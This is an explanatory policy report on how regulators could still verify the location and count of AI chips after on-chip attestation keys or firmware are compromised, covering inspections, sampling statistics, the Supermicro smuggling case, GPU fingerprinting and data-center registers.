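# Verifying AI chips after their built-in controls have been broken

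## What can no longer be trusted once a chip's built-in controls are broken?

AI chips are the processors on which developers train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. Governments that want some control over AI often start with these chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons. Computing power is detectable, because training a large model takes buildings and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply chips, and quantifiable, because one can count operations. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several proposed treaties would require states to account for the chips they hold and how they use them.

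A seller loses track of a chip soon after the sale. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, neither exporters nor US officials have a reliable way of knowing who holds a chip once it has gone abroad. Many proposals therefore rely partly on the chip itself. An *on-chip mechanism* is a function built into an AI chip or its firmware (the low-level software that operates the hardware) that reports on or restricts the chip for a regulator or treaty body.

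If someone defeats these mechanisms, the regulator can still use *fallback verification*, which means checking compliance by methods that do not depend on them, such as inspections, registers of data centers, measurements of power and cooling, and export records. How much the fallback has to replace depends on what the mechanisms did and which secret the attacker has.

### What the mechanisms are for

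Proponents want on-chip mechanisms to prove a chip's identity, report its location, meter its use and enforce a license.

Identity comes first, because a chip's other reports mean little if nobody knows which chip they concern. Verifiers check identity through *attestation*, a cryptographically signed statement by a chip about its identity, firmware or configuration. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) explains that each modern AI chip carries its own private key, which is a secret number. The chip uses this key to sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot produce one. A valid signature shows that some holder of the private key signed the message, which is as good as showing that the chip did, as long as the key never leaves the chip.

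Metering means counting the operations a chip performs, so that a regulator could tell a large training run from lighter use. Nvidia's H100 already contains counters for operations and data traffic, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for governance against an adversary, because engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them. A more ambitious design in Ansari's survey spreads 10,000 small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, across the chip. Every block holds a usage allowance that shrinks as the chip computes. Together, the blocks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100.

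A license relies on such a meter. In what CNAS calls offline licensing, the chip needs an active license to run, uses it up as it works, and then slows down or switches off. The security blocks would check each new license against public keys that the factory fixed in the silicon.

These four functions are at very different stages of development. Attestation exists in products on sale today. Location checks could follow soon. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. On-chip metering still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop it, and four more years before enough chips would have it. If chips were compromised in the near future, a regulator would therefore mostly lose evidence about identity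 and location, because the chips would not yet provide much else.

### How a location check works

The leading proposal for locating chips relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the exchange as follows.

1. A trusted "landmark" server, whose position the regulator knows, sends the chip a challenge. This is normally a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old answer.
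2. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and returns the reply.
3. The server checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.
4. The server converts the delay into a distance.

If the round trip takes a time *t* and light travels at speed *c*, the device that answered is at most *ct*/2 away. Suppose a server in Singapore receives a reply after 4 milliseconds. Light covers about 300,000 kilometers a second, so the signal can have gone at most 600 kilometers out and 600 back. Whatever answered is within 600 kilometers of Singapore and therefore not in mainland China. (Signals in optical fiber travel at about two thirds of that speed, so the true distance is probably under 400 kilometers.)

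A quick reply is strong evidence that the responder is nearby, because nothing can make a distant chip reply sooner than the bound allows. A slow reply shows very little about location, since congestion or roundabout routing may have delayed it. Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the responder must be within range of each. Converting internet delays into a precise position remains hard, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests satellite links as a complement or substitute. Export control often needs only a coarse location, because the regulator mainly wants to know that the chip is not in a prohibited country.

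Suppose someone has copied the chip's private key onto an ordinary computer in Singapore and moved the chip to Shenzhen. The server sends its challenge, and the computer returns a valid signature within 4 milliseconds. This proves only that some device holding the key is near Singapore, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the secrecy of the private key as the main security issue for on-chip location schemes. Better clocks and more landmarks do not help, because they only locate the computer more precisely.

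A missing reply is still somewhat useful. If a chip that should be in Singapore stops answering, an inspector has a reason to go and look. But an operator with a copy of the chip's key can avoid this by answering in the chip's place.

### What each compromise voids

A chip's own key is the last link in a chain of trust that starts with the *root key*. The root key is either a secret or a public key fixed in silicon that checks signatures, and all other trust in the chip's identity and firmware depends on it. In Nvidia's version, the chip measures its firmware and signs the measurements with certificates that lead back to the company's root of trust. A remote Nvidia service then compares the measurements with reference values that the company generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

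Manufacturers also use a firmware-signing key to mark their firmware as genuine so that the chip will run it. Anyone who steals this key can write altered firmware that the chip will accept.

The table shows what would follow from the loss of each secret. These consequences are inferred from how such chains are built, not taken from published findings, and the details would vary with the design.

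| Compromised secret | What becomes worthless | What on-chip evidence may survive | What remains true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip's private key | That chip's identity statements, location replies and signed usage reports | Attestations from all other chips; the license lock on the chip, if the attacker took only the key | A factory made the chip, a dealer sold it, someone installed it, and it draws power when it runs |
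| The root key of a whole generation | Any identity or location claim that rests on the root alone, including claims on behalf of chips that never existed | Attestations from generations with a separate root; signatures that match a chip's public key as recorded before the theft | Factories made a certain number of these chips, dealers sold them, buyers installed them, and they draw power |
| The firmware-signing key | Reports about firmware and configuration; any meter or license check that runs in firmware | Identity and location, if firmware cannot read or misuse the private key; limits built into fixed circuitry | The same chips left the factory, reached buyers and went into servers, and they draw power whatever firmware they run |

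The theft of one chip's key is a contained problem if the regulator learns of it, because the regulator can then remove that chip from its list of trusted chips and send someone to find it. But replies signed with a copied key look the same as replies signed with the original, so the regulator can't detect the theft from the replies.

A stolen root secret is much worse. If the regulator had already recorded every chip's public key at the factory, a thief who could certify new keys would still be unable to sign for the chips on that list. Without such a list, or if the manufacturer had derived all the chips' keys from the stolen secret, the regulator could not tell a forged chip from a real one. IAPS recommends pairing location checks with a central chip registry for general enforcement reasons, and the risk of a stolen root secret seems to be another reason to have one.

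The firmware case is the least clear-cut. Altered firmware could report the measurements of the approved version, so a "pass" would no longer show that the chip is running approved firmware. Whether the location check can still be trusted depends on whether the altered firmware can access the private key, and an outsider may not be able to tell.

Repair could be slow because a manufacturer can replace firmware remotely but cannot change a public key fixed in silicon. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* estimates that new chips with better security would take at least two years, including the time to test them and persuade all parties that nobody had planted a backdoor. The old chips would keep running in the meantime.

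For AI chips, all this is so far only a possibility, though attackers and security researchers have extracted keys from other commercial hardware. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) says that adversaries with physical access could extract the keys that location checks depend on, and proposes identifying chips by their physical fingerprints instead. The possibility is worth taking seriously. CNAS notes that commercial mechanisms are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware. A state that wanted to cheat on a treaty would also have thousands of chips to practice on.

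Designers could make the attack harder. One proposal, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), seals the AI chip and a trusted security processor inside an enclosure, and an attempt to open it could destroy the chip. Ansari argues that designers should aim for tamper-evident hardware, on which interference leaves traces, rather than absolute resistance, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency's verification of nuclear material. That seems right, but somebody has to look for the traces, so a regulator who relies on tamper evidence needs inspectors before anything has gone wrong.

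### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service introduced in December 2025, is the closest thing to a deployed system of this kind. It began as a management tool for data center operators. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs described it at launch as opt-in software that customers install themselves and that cannot disable a GPU. Jacobs concluded that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling because operators could decline to take part.

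Nvidia has since removed that choice for some customers. In November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enroll if they wanted official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Then, on 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool. The announcement said the purpose was to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits", according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls. A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make location verification a legal requirement for exported chips.

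The service uses an agent, a small program on each server that reads data from the machine and sends it to Nvidia. The agent is open source and changes nothing on the host. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the data the agent reports: each GPU's serial number, unique identifier and firmware version; the server's public and private network addresses; and running figures for power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. Integrity checks run daily or on demand.

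Location is the weak part, and the list has no separate field for it. Tom's Hardware reports that the software estimates position from telemetry and network delays, and that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. The dashboard sorts machines into "Compute Zones", such as a data center or a country, but the operator assigns these zones, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for locating chips through mobile networks, notes that Nvidia's attestation covers the state of the firmware but not the chip's location.

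Coverage also varies by chip generation. Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips attest within the service. For an H100, which is a Hopper chip, Fleet Intelligence therefore gives the regulator the agent's report with no signed integrity check to support it. The H100 can attest through Nvidia's separate tools, and Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* states that the procedure there is identical for Hopper and Blackwell.

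Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs, a figure CBS News also reports in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. 100,000 is about 0.5 percent (calculated here) of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, a total that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) takes from the research group Epoch AI. The comparison is rough because the 20.2 million includes chips from all makers.

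If Nvidia's keys leaked, the signed integrity checks could no longer be trusted. The serial numbers and power readings would still arrive, but they come from software on a machine that the operator controls, and Nvidia's description mentions signatures only for the integrity measurements. A regulator should probably treat them as the operator's declaration, which is useful mainly because an inspector can compare it with what is in the racks. Nvidia seems to accept that software is not enough, since it says it will also check customer sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for providers that fail to comply.

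### What the fallback has to do

Judging whether other methods can make up for the loss requires a measure of success. This report uses *assurance*, the probability that a violation of a stated size would be detected within a stated time, given together with the false alarm rate. For example, a method might offer a 90 percent chance of detecting within six months that 1,000 chips have left a site, with two false alarms a year (these numbers are invented). A claim that omits any of these parts is too easy to meet. Without the false alarm rate, for instance, a method that raises an alarm every day would meet the claim, because it would catch every violation. Even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms at scale. A check that wrongly flags one chip in 10,000 would flag about 2,000 in a single pass over 20.2 million chips.

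A newer chip can do the work of several older ones, so size is usually measured in *H100-equivalents* (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten equate a 10-megawatt facility with roughly 10,000 H100e, or about one kilowatt per H100e.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, also divide enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks, which suits the fallback. A verifying body has to monitor known chips, track new ones as factories produce them, and find hidden ones. The paper covers only technical feasibility, not legal or political obstacles, so its verdicts are somewhat optimistic.

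For known chips, Koopmanschap and Barten would gather every chip into monitored facilities and combine inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power and network measurements, repeat runs of declared workloads, and on-chip mechanisms. A compromise removes the on-chip mechanisms. The power and network measurements come from *off-chip devices*, which are separate instruments attached to the equipment around the chip. Koopmanschap and Barten think these devices might cover chips that have no security of their own, but leave open whether they can in every case. If doubt remains, the verifying body can have the power cut.

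Verifying new chips depends less on signatures. Only a few companies make advanced chips, their memory and the machines that produce them, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its installation, and in the worst case governments could halt production.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first verification task to become infeasible as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, because a small facility looks much like any other building. Even when intact, on-chip mechanisms give little direct help, since the owner of a hidden chip can keep it from responding, but they help indirectly by raising an alarm when a known chip goes missing. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that if all new chips enter monitored sites, a verifying body has to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. That holds only while the known chips stay where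 they are. After a compromise, the owner can move a chip and use a copy of its key to keep responding from the old address, so the verifying body has to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasts.

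## Can inspectors still establish which chips are at a site?

Inspection still works after any of the thefts described above, because an owner can't use a copied key to fool someone who opens the server and looks. It requires a *declared site*, a data center whose operator has reported its location and chips to the verifying body, and the operator must let inspectors in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of counting chips at such sites as high and estimates that preparation would take less than a year.

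Inspectors can establish with good confidence how many working chips of the declared type a site holds. Establishing whether they are the same chips as last year is harder and depends mostly on earlier records.

### An inspection that ignores the chip's signature

The steps below draw on *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a scheme for detecting banned training runs. Neither source contains the whole sequence, and some details are inferred from what would go wrong without them.

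1. **Fix the inventory.** The operator hands over a list of every chip, with its type, serial number, server and position in the rack. From then on, nothing moves without an inspector present. An operator who could still edit the list would delete whatever the inspectors failed to find.
2. **Draw a random sample.** The inspectors choose positions from the list only after they arrive, with a method that the operator can't predict. An operator who knew the sample a day earlier could move real chips into the chosen slots.
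3. **Open the servers.** The inspectors check that there is a chip in each chosen slot and compare its serial number with the list. Shavit notes that manufacturers often burn this number into the chip, where people can read it both digitally and by eye. After a compromise, the digital reading is worth little because it may pass through altered firmware.
4. **Test the chip.** The inspectors give it a task that only a working chip of that type can finish in time.
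5. **Record its physical identity.** This means photographs, surface markings, a tag that the inspectors attach themselves and, if the technique matures, a fingerprint of the chip's behavior.
6. **Seal and watch.** The inspectors close the server with a seal that shows any later opening, and leave cameras and controlled entrances to cover the time until the next visit.

Identifying the chips depends mostly on the test, because altered firmware could return any model name but can't give a chip memory or speed it doesn't have.

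Such a test might work like this on an H100 (the design and arithmetic are illustrative). The inspector unplugs the server from the network and types in a fresh random number. The chip expands this number into two matrices, each with 100,000 rows and 100,000 columns, and multiplies them to get a third. At two bytes per entry, the three matrices fill 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory. The multiplication takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or two seconds at 10¹⁵ operations a second, the rate Shavit uses for the H100. A gaming card with 24 gigabytes would not have room for the matrices, and a chip a third as fast would need six seconds. Real chips run somewhat below their nominal speed, so inspectors would have to set the time limit by timing the test on H100s they already trust.

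The inspector can check the answer on a laptop, without a second H100. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that one can check whether *C* = *AB* by picking a random vector *x* and comparing *Cx* with *A*(*Bx*). If the product is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. For matrices of this size, the check takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations, roughly 30,000 times fewer than the multiplication.

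Unplugging the network matters because a fake could otherwise pass the task to a real H100 elsewhere, much as the computer in Singapore answered for the chip in Shenzhen. Many AI servers hold eight GPUs, and one real chip inside a server might likewise answer for seven fakes in turn, so the inspector should test all eight at the same time.

A chip that passes is an H100 or something at least as good, but the test doesn't show which H100 it is. For many purposes that doesn't matter, because an operator who swaps a declared H100 for an undeclared one still has one chip at the site and one hidden. Individual identity matters when an operator could show the same chip twice, say at one site on Monday and at another on Thursday. Inspecting all of an operator's sites on the same day would prevent this without identifying individual chips, though it takes more inspectors at once. Identity also matters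 to an export investigator who wants to trace a smuggled chip back to its first buyer.

### How many chips to check

Nobody needs to test every chip. Suppose a site declares *N* chips, of which *d* are missing or fake, and the inspectors check *n* of them at random. Any one fake escapes the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, so all *d* of them escape with a probability of about (1 − *n*/*N*)^*d*. If the inspectors want to catch at least one with probability *p*, they can set this expression equal to 1 − *p* and solve for *n*:

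*n* ≈ *N*(1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*d*))

If a site declares 50,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing or fake, inspectors need about 50,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)), or 150, random checks for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing or fake chip. If only 100 are missing or fake, they need about 1,480 checks.

These figures assume that the test detects every fake in the sample. If it detects only half of them, the probability that all the fakes go undetected becomes (1 − *n*/2*N*)^*d*, because a fake must be sampled and then also fail the test. The required sample doubles.

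| Fake chips among 50,000 | Checks with a perfect test | Checks if the test recognizes half the fakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 150 | about 300 |
| 100 | about 1,480 | about 2,950 |
| 10 | about 12,900 | about 25,900 |

The last row shows where sampling stops being useful. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one fake, the formula gives roughly 3*N*/*d* checks, so the number depends on the fraction of chips that are fake and hardly at all on the size of the site. An operator who hides 2 percent of its chips is about equally likely to be caught by 150 checks whether it owns 50,000 chips or 500,000. An operator can easily hide ten chips, but they would be of little use for a large training run.

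Shavit assumes that one inspector can verify at least 1,000 chips a year, especially if somebody brings the chips to a central location. On that assumption, 150 checks would occupy one inspector for about eight weeks, and 1,480 checks would keep a team of ten busy for about as long. (What this adds up to worldwide belongs with the other costs.)

The chance of finding missing chips also depends on how inspectors draw the sample. Picking one chip at random in each of 150 servers gives about a 95 percent chance of finding a gap, however the cheat has spread the gaps. Testing all eight chips in each of 19 servers would be more convenient and involves about as many checks (152), but a cheat would probably remove whole servers, in which case checking eight chips in one server reveals little more than checking one. If the 1,000 missing chips came from 125 complete servers out of 6,250, opening 19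 servers would find a gap only about a third of the time.

If the test wrongly fails 1 percent of genuine chips, an inspection with 150 checks will produce one or two false alarms on average, and one with 1,480 checks will produce about 15. Repeating the test removes most false alarms caused by chance. It doesn't help with genuine chips that have broken down, so the operator should have to declare these in advance.

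Sampling of this kind has a history in AI governance. Shavit's 2023 proposal had a more ambitious aim, which was to find out whether any of an owner's chips had taken part in a banned training run. Firmware on each chip would, at random moments, save a short digest of the part of the AI model then in its memory. Inspectors would later collect the digests from a sample of chips, and the owner would have to account for each one. To find at least one chip with evidence of the run with probability *p*, they would need to check *s* chips in every monitoring period:

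*s* ≥ [log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − (*H*/*aTC*)(1 − e^(−*fT*ₘ)))] × *T*ₘ/*T*

*C* is the number of chips the owner has, *H* the number of operations in the run, *a* the operations one chip can do in a day, and *T* the length of the run in days. *H*/*aT* is the number of chips the run must have occupied, and *H*/*aTC* is their share of the total. The term with the exponential is the chance that a chip used in the run saved at least one digest during a monitoring period of *T*ₘ days, if it saves *f* digests a day on average. Otherwise, the reasoning is the same as in the simpler formula, with participating chips in place of fakes.

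Shavit calculates that for an owner with 100,000 H100s, 771 checks a year would give a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. Catching a run the size of the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take about 24,300 checks a year, because just ten H100s could complete it in a year.

Much of this scheme fails if the firmware-signing key leaks, because an attacker can then install firmware that saves false digests or none at all. Shavit wrote that an owner with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation, and he relied on inspectors to notice the damage that most hardware attacks leave behind. But installing altered firmware with a stolen signing key leaves no physical damage for inspectors to notice. The sampling mathematics and the physical checks still work in the fallback, but they can show only where the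 chips are and no longer what they did.

### The Supermicro indictment

A criminal case shows what happens when inspectors rely on labels. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with ties to Supermicro, a Californian company that builds AI servers: its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang of its Taiwan office, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. The company is not a defendant, and it told Fortune that the alleged conduct broke its policies and compliance controls (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*).

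The Department of Justice press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that an unnamed company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their end user. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. The $2.5 billion is the value of the purchases, though news reports often give it as the value of the smuggled goods. The release gives a figure for the diversion only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China.

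To hide the gap, the defendants allegedly filled storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, physical replicas that did not work. They allegedly prepared them for two audits, one by Supermicro's own compliance team in August 2025 and the other an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Sun and a broker allegedly reused some of the dummies for the Commerce inspection. According to the Department of Justice, surveillance cameras recorded the two men at work, allegedly using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the boxes and dummies. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, dates the staging to December 2025 and adds that Sun allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

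Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027, that Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and that Chang has not appeared in court. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the court has moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027. No court has yet tested the allegations against Liaw and Chang at trial.

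If the allegations are accurate, a sticker with a server's serial number did not prove that the server was there. The dummies could not switch on, so they would have failed the simplest version of the test described above. If only half the servers in a warehouse had been dummies, an inspector who tried to switch on five at random would have had a 97 percent chance of finding at least one dummy.

The deception was easier because the servers were supposedly in storage, and nobody expects a boxed server to draw power or respond to a message. A verifying body should therefore insist on switching on stored chips as well as installed ones. It should also measure their memory and speed, because a state could make more convincing replicas by putting cheap working graphics cards inside them.

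### Recognizing a chip by its physical fingerprint

Stickers can be moved and keys can leak, so researchers have looked for a way to identify a chip from its hardware. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Wayne Tee and Jonathan Happel, uses the tiny manufacturing differences that make each GPU unique. An H200 GPU contains many small processing units that work in parallel. The fingerprinting program makes them race to read a shared counter and add one to it, again and again. Each unit records the values it reads, which show the order in which the units reached the counter. The manufacturing differences affect that order, and the full list of values is the fingerprint.

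A single fingerprint per chip would be as easy to copy as a password. The program therefore starts from a random number, or seed, that decides which part of each unit is used in each round and how long it waits. A different seed produces a different fingerprint on the same chip. Before the sale, someone runs the program on every chip with many seeds and stores the results. To check a chip later, the verifier picks a stored seed it hasn't used before and compares the new result with the record.

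Tee and Happel tried this on 24 H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran each of two seeds ten times per chip, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the record and the other two as the later check. The closest match in the record was the correct chip 98.8 percent of the time. When they ran the check twice and kept the better match, the match was correct every time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent.

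This is a promising result from a very small test. Finding the right chip among 24 is much easier than finding it among 50,000, where many more chips could have similar fingerprints by chance. Tee and Happel expect that larger numbers would require more runs at both stages. Even at 24 chips, the lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to an error rate of 1.5 percent, or about two misidentified chips in a sample of 150. The accuracy figure also doesn't cover the case that would matter most to an inspector, a smuggled or substitute chip that nobody had registered. The experiment always picked the closest match from the record, and an unregistered chip would have a closest match too. An inspector needs a threshold for how poor the closest match must be before a chip is treated as unregistered, along with error rates for that threshold.

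It is also unclear whether fingerprints last, because the experiment did not establish that they stay the same after transport, after restarts or across a range of temperatures. A GPU in a busy data center goes through all of these over several years. Someone might also write software that imitates a particular chip. Tee and Happel developed their program largely by trial and error, because Nvidia does not publish the chip's inner workings, and they say that proving it secure would take repeated attempts to break it. They suggest keeping several fingerprinting programs in reserve, so that a cheater could never be sure which one inspectors would use next.

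The method was designed for remote location checks, which also depend on timing. It would probably be more reliable if an inspector used it on site. With the server open and the network unplugged, nobody can relay the question to a chip elsewhere, and a few milliseconds' variation in the program's running time no longer matters.

The method depends on a fingerprint recorded beforehand, and the millions of chips already in use have none, apart from any that researchers may have measured. Inspectors could record fingerprints at their first visit. That would later show that a chip is the one they saw last year, but not that it is the one a particular buyer imported three years earlier. A manufacturer that began recording fingerprints today would give a later verifying body many more records to compare chips against, and this would add some seconds or minutes of testing per chip.

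### Seals, cameras and controlled entrances

An inspection shows only which chips are at a site that day. If inspectors come back a year later, the operator could have removed 1,000 chips for eleven months and returned them in time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* makes the same point and recommends continuous monitoring wherever routine visits would be too infrequent to detect chips being moved. The aim is *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record of where controlled items have been, kept by seals, cameras or repeated counts. Inspectors have to start their count again only if that record is broken, as it was for the International Atomic Energy Agency in Iran.

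Cameras can catch what seals miss. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* suggests that inspectors point their own cameras at the chips to show that nobody is removing, adding or modifying any. It would be sensible for the verifying body to hold the keys that protect the footage, so that a leak at the chipmaker doesn't compromise the footage as well.

Routine repairs will cause most of the problems in tracking chips. Suppose that 5 percent of the chips fail each year (an invented but not extreme figure). A site with 50,000 chips would replace 2,500 a year, or about seven a day, and each replacement would mean breaking a seal. An operator could declare working chips broken and remove them with the scrap. Inspectors would therefore need to test the chips reported as failed or watch their destruction, and they would probably need staff on site.

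Perimeter and portal monitoring, a method from arms control, deals with the same traffic at the edge of the site. Everything that enters or leaves passes through a few gates that both sides watch. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* considers this feasible within two years and says data centers' existing fences and cameras are likely to be good enough, provided both sides can monitor them.

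The precedent is the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how each side reported the number, types and locations of its treaty-limited weapons. The other side checked these reports with satellites and with on-site inspections that mostly involved simple measurement. The procedure for chips is similar, with inspectors visiting sites to check a declared list.

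Portal monitoring had begun a few years earlier, under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors lived next to a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched its gate around the clock. They could check any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, and START continued the practice at Votkinsk.

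Baker finds no known major failure in the systems that verified these treaties. This record is encouraging, but it covers a period with at most a few known attempts at serious violations, so it is weaker evidence of how the systems would have handled a determined cheat.

Chips are also much easier to smuggle than missiles. A missile needs a truck or a railcar, but an H100 fits in a backpack, so the guards at a data center would have to search people and hand luggage. It helps the guards that a useful diversion takes many chips. If someone carries out 100 chips one at a time and the guards have a 5 percent chance of spotting each one, the chance that all 100 get through is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. This assumes that each trip is an independent risk. A single bribed guard could let every chip through, which is a good reason for both sides to have people at the gate.

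None of these layers is strong enough to rely on alone. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on equipment that monitors could add to existing data centers, proposes a design that does not rely on fingerprints, seals or signing keys as the only defense against counterfeits and tampering. Everything else in the design depends on guards, access controls and inspection.

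### Intrusiveness and commercial secrets

Operators have good reasons to keep inspectors out. A data center may hold customers' data, unpublished methods, and the weights of an AI model that was very expensive to train. A state might also worry that inspectors will plant something, or that someone will use a list of data centers to choose targets.

Arms controllers have usually protected sensitive information through *managed access*, which lets the host hide whatever doesn't bear on the agreed question. Under START, the host could cover a missile's warheads during an inspection, so inspectors could count them but learned little about their design. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host shroud sensitive equipment and log off its computers during a challenge inspection.

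Chips suit this approach rather well because the inspectors don't need to know what is in the memory. The operator can move its work to other machines, take out the storage drives and clear the chip before anyone opens the server. The test then runs on random numbers. Both sides would want to examine the test software beforehand, and the operator could wipe the server before using it again.

Shavit offers a further option for operators who don't want inspectors in the building. Since the chips sit in servers that are easy to remove, the operator could send the sampled servers, without their storage, to a neutral inspection site. This protects secrets better but weakens the inspection. Inspectors outside the building can't see whether a server came from the slot they chose, so someone they trust would still have to watch the removal and travel with the shipment. The inspectors would also learn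 nothing about racks missing from the declared list.

Baker answers the secrecy objection with historical precedents. Nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. They also accepted the risk of having inspectors near sensitive equipment. Revealing a data center's address seems modest by comparison. But Baker expects the challenges to become manageable only if someone first develops secure and private ways to inspect chips. He also notes that states probably care less about AI security than they did about nuclear weapons, which makes them less willing to accept inspectors. His analysis assumes verification through mechanisms on the chips themselves. Without those mechanisms, inspectors have to do more, which strengthens the secrecy objection.

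The disruption should be tolerable, since a sample of 150 chips is 0.3 percent of a site with 50,000, and a sample of 1,480 is about 3 percent. Taking a server out of a large training run can interrupt the whole run, so operators would want spare machines ready and some say over the timing, but the inspectors would still choose the servers.

Managed access must not let the operator hide chips. Shavit compares inspections to financial audits, in which a refusal to cooperate is a sign of guilt. That is probably too harsh for a company protecting a trade secret, but the verifying body still can't assume that chips are present in places it hasn't seen. If the operator closes off a room with 1,000 declared chips, the random sample provides no evidence about them, so the body should count them as missing until someone tests them.

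## Can a register of data centers show that chips are missing?

An inspector who samples a site compares its racks with the operator's own list. If the operator received 60,000 chips and listed only 50,000, every check can succeed while 10,000 chips are somewhere else. To notice this, a verifying body has to learn from someone other than the operator how many chips the operator received. A register of data centers helps if it holds outside records to compare with the operators' declarations. Seven of the eight proposals for international AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a registry of chip locations.

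A register of data centers can show that chips are missing when the number is large, probably several thousand or more in a medium-sized country. It can't show where they went, and many gaps have innocent explanations.

### What to record, and who can confirm it

A useful register lists each chip as well as each building. The design below is inferred from recent smuggling cases, not copied from an existing register.

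| Entry | Who can confirm it besides the operator | How it can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Site address and electrical capacity | Landlord, electricity utility | An affiliate holds the lease |
| Owner and end user | Seller, banks, company registries | The buyer is a front for someone else |
| Chip model and number | Chipmaker, packaging plant, server assembler, customs | The record counts servers or dollars instead of chips |
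| Serial numbers | Chipmaker and server assembler, from production and warranty files | Someone forges a number or moves a sticker |
| Transfers | Customs offices at both ends, freight companies | The exporter declares nothing |
| Failures and disposals | Manufacturer's warranty department, recycler | The operator reports working chips as broken |

The records are best at the start of a chip's life. Packaging plants, which join the processor to its memory, have records of how many finished chips they have shipped, and there are very few of these plants. After that, many companies handle the chips. Nvidia sells most of its data center GPUs through intermediaries, according to Tom's Hardware, so its sales records often don't show which building the chips end up in. Governments may know even less. In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister was still urging Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers,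 according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

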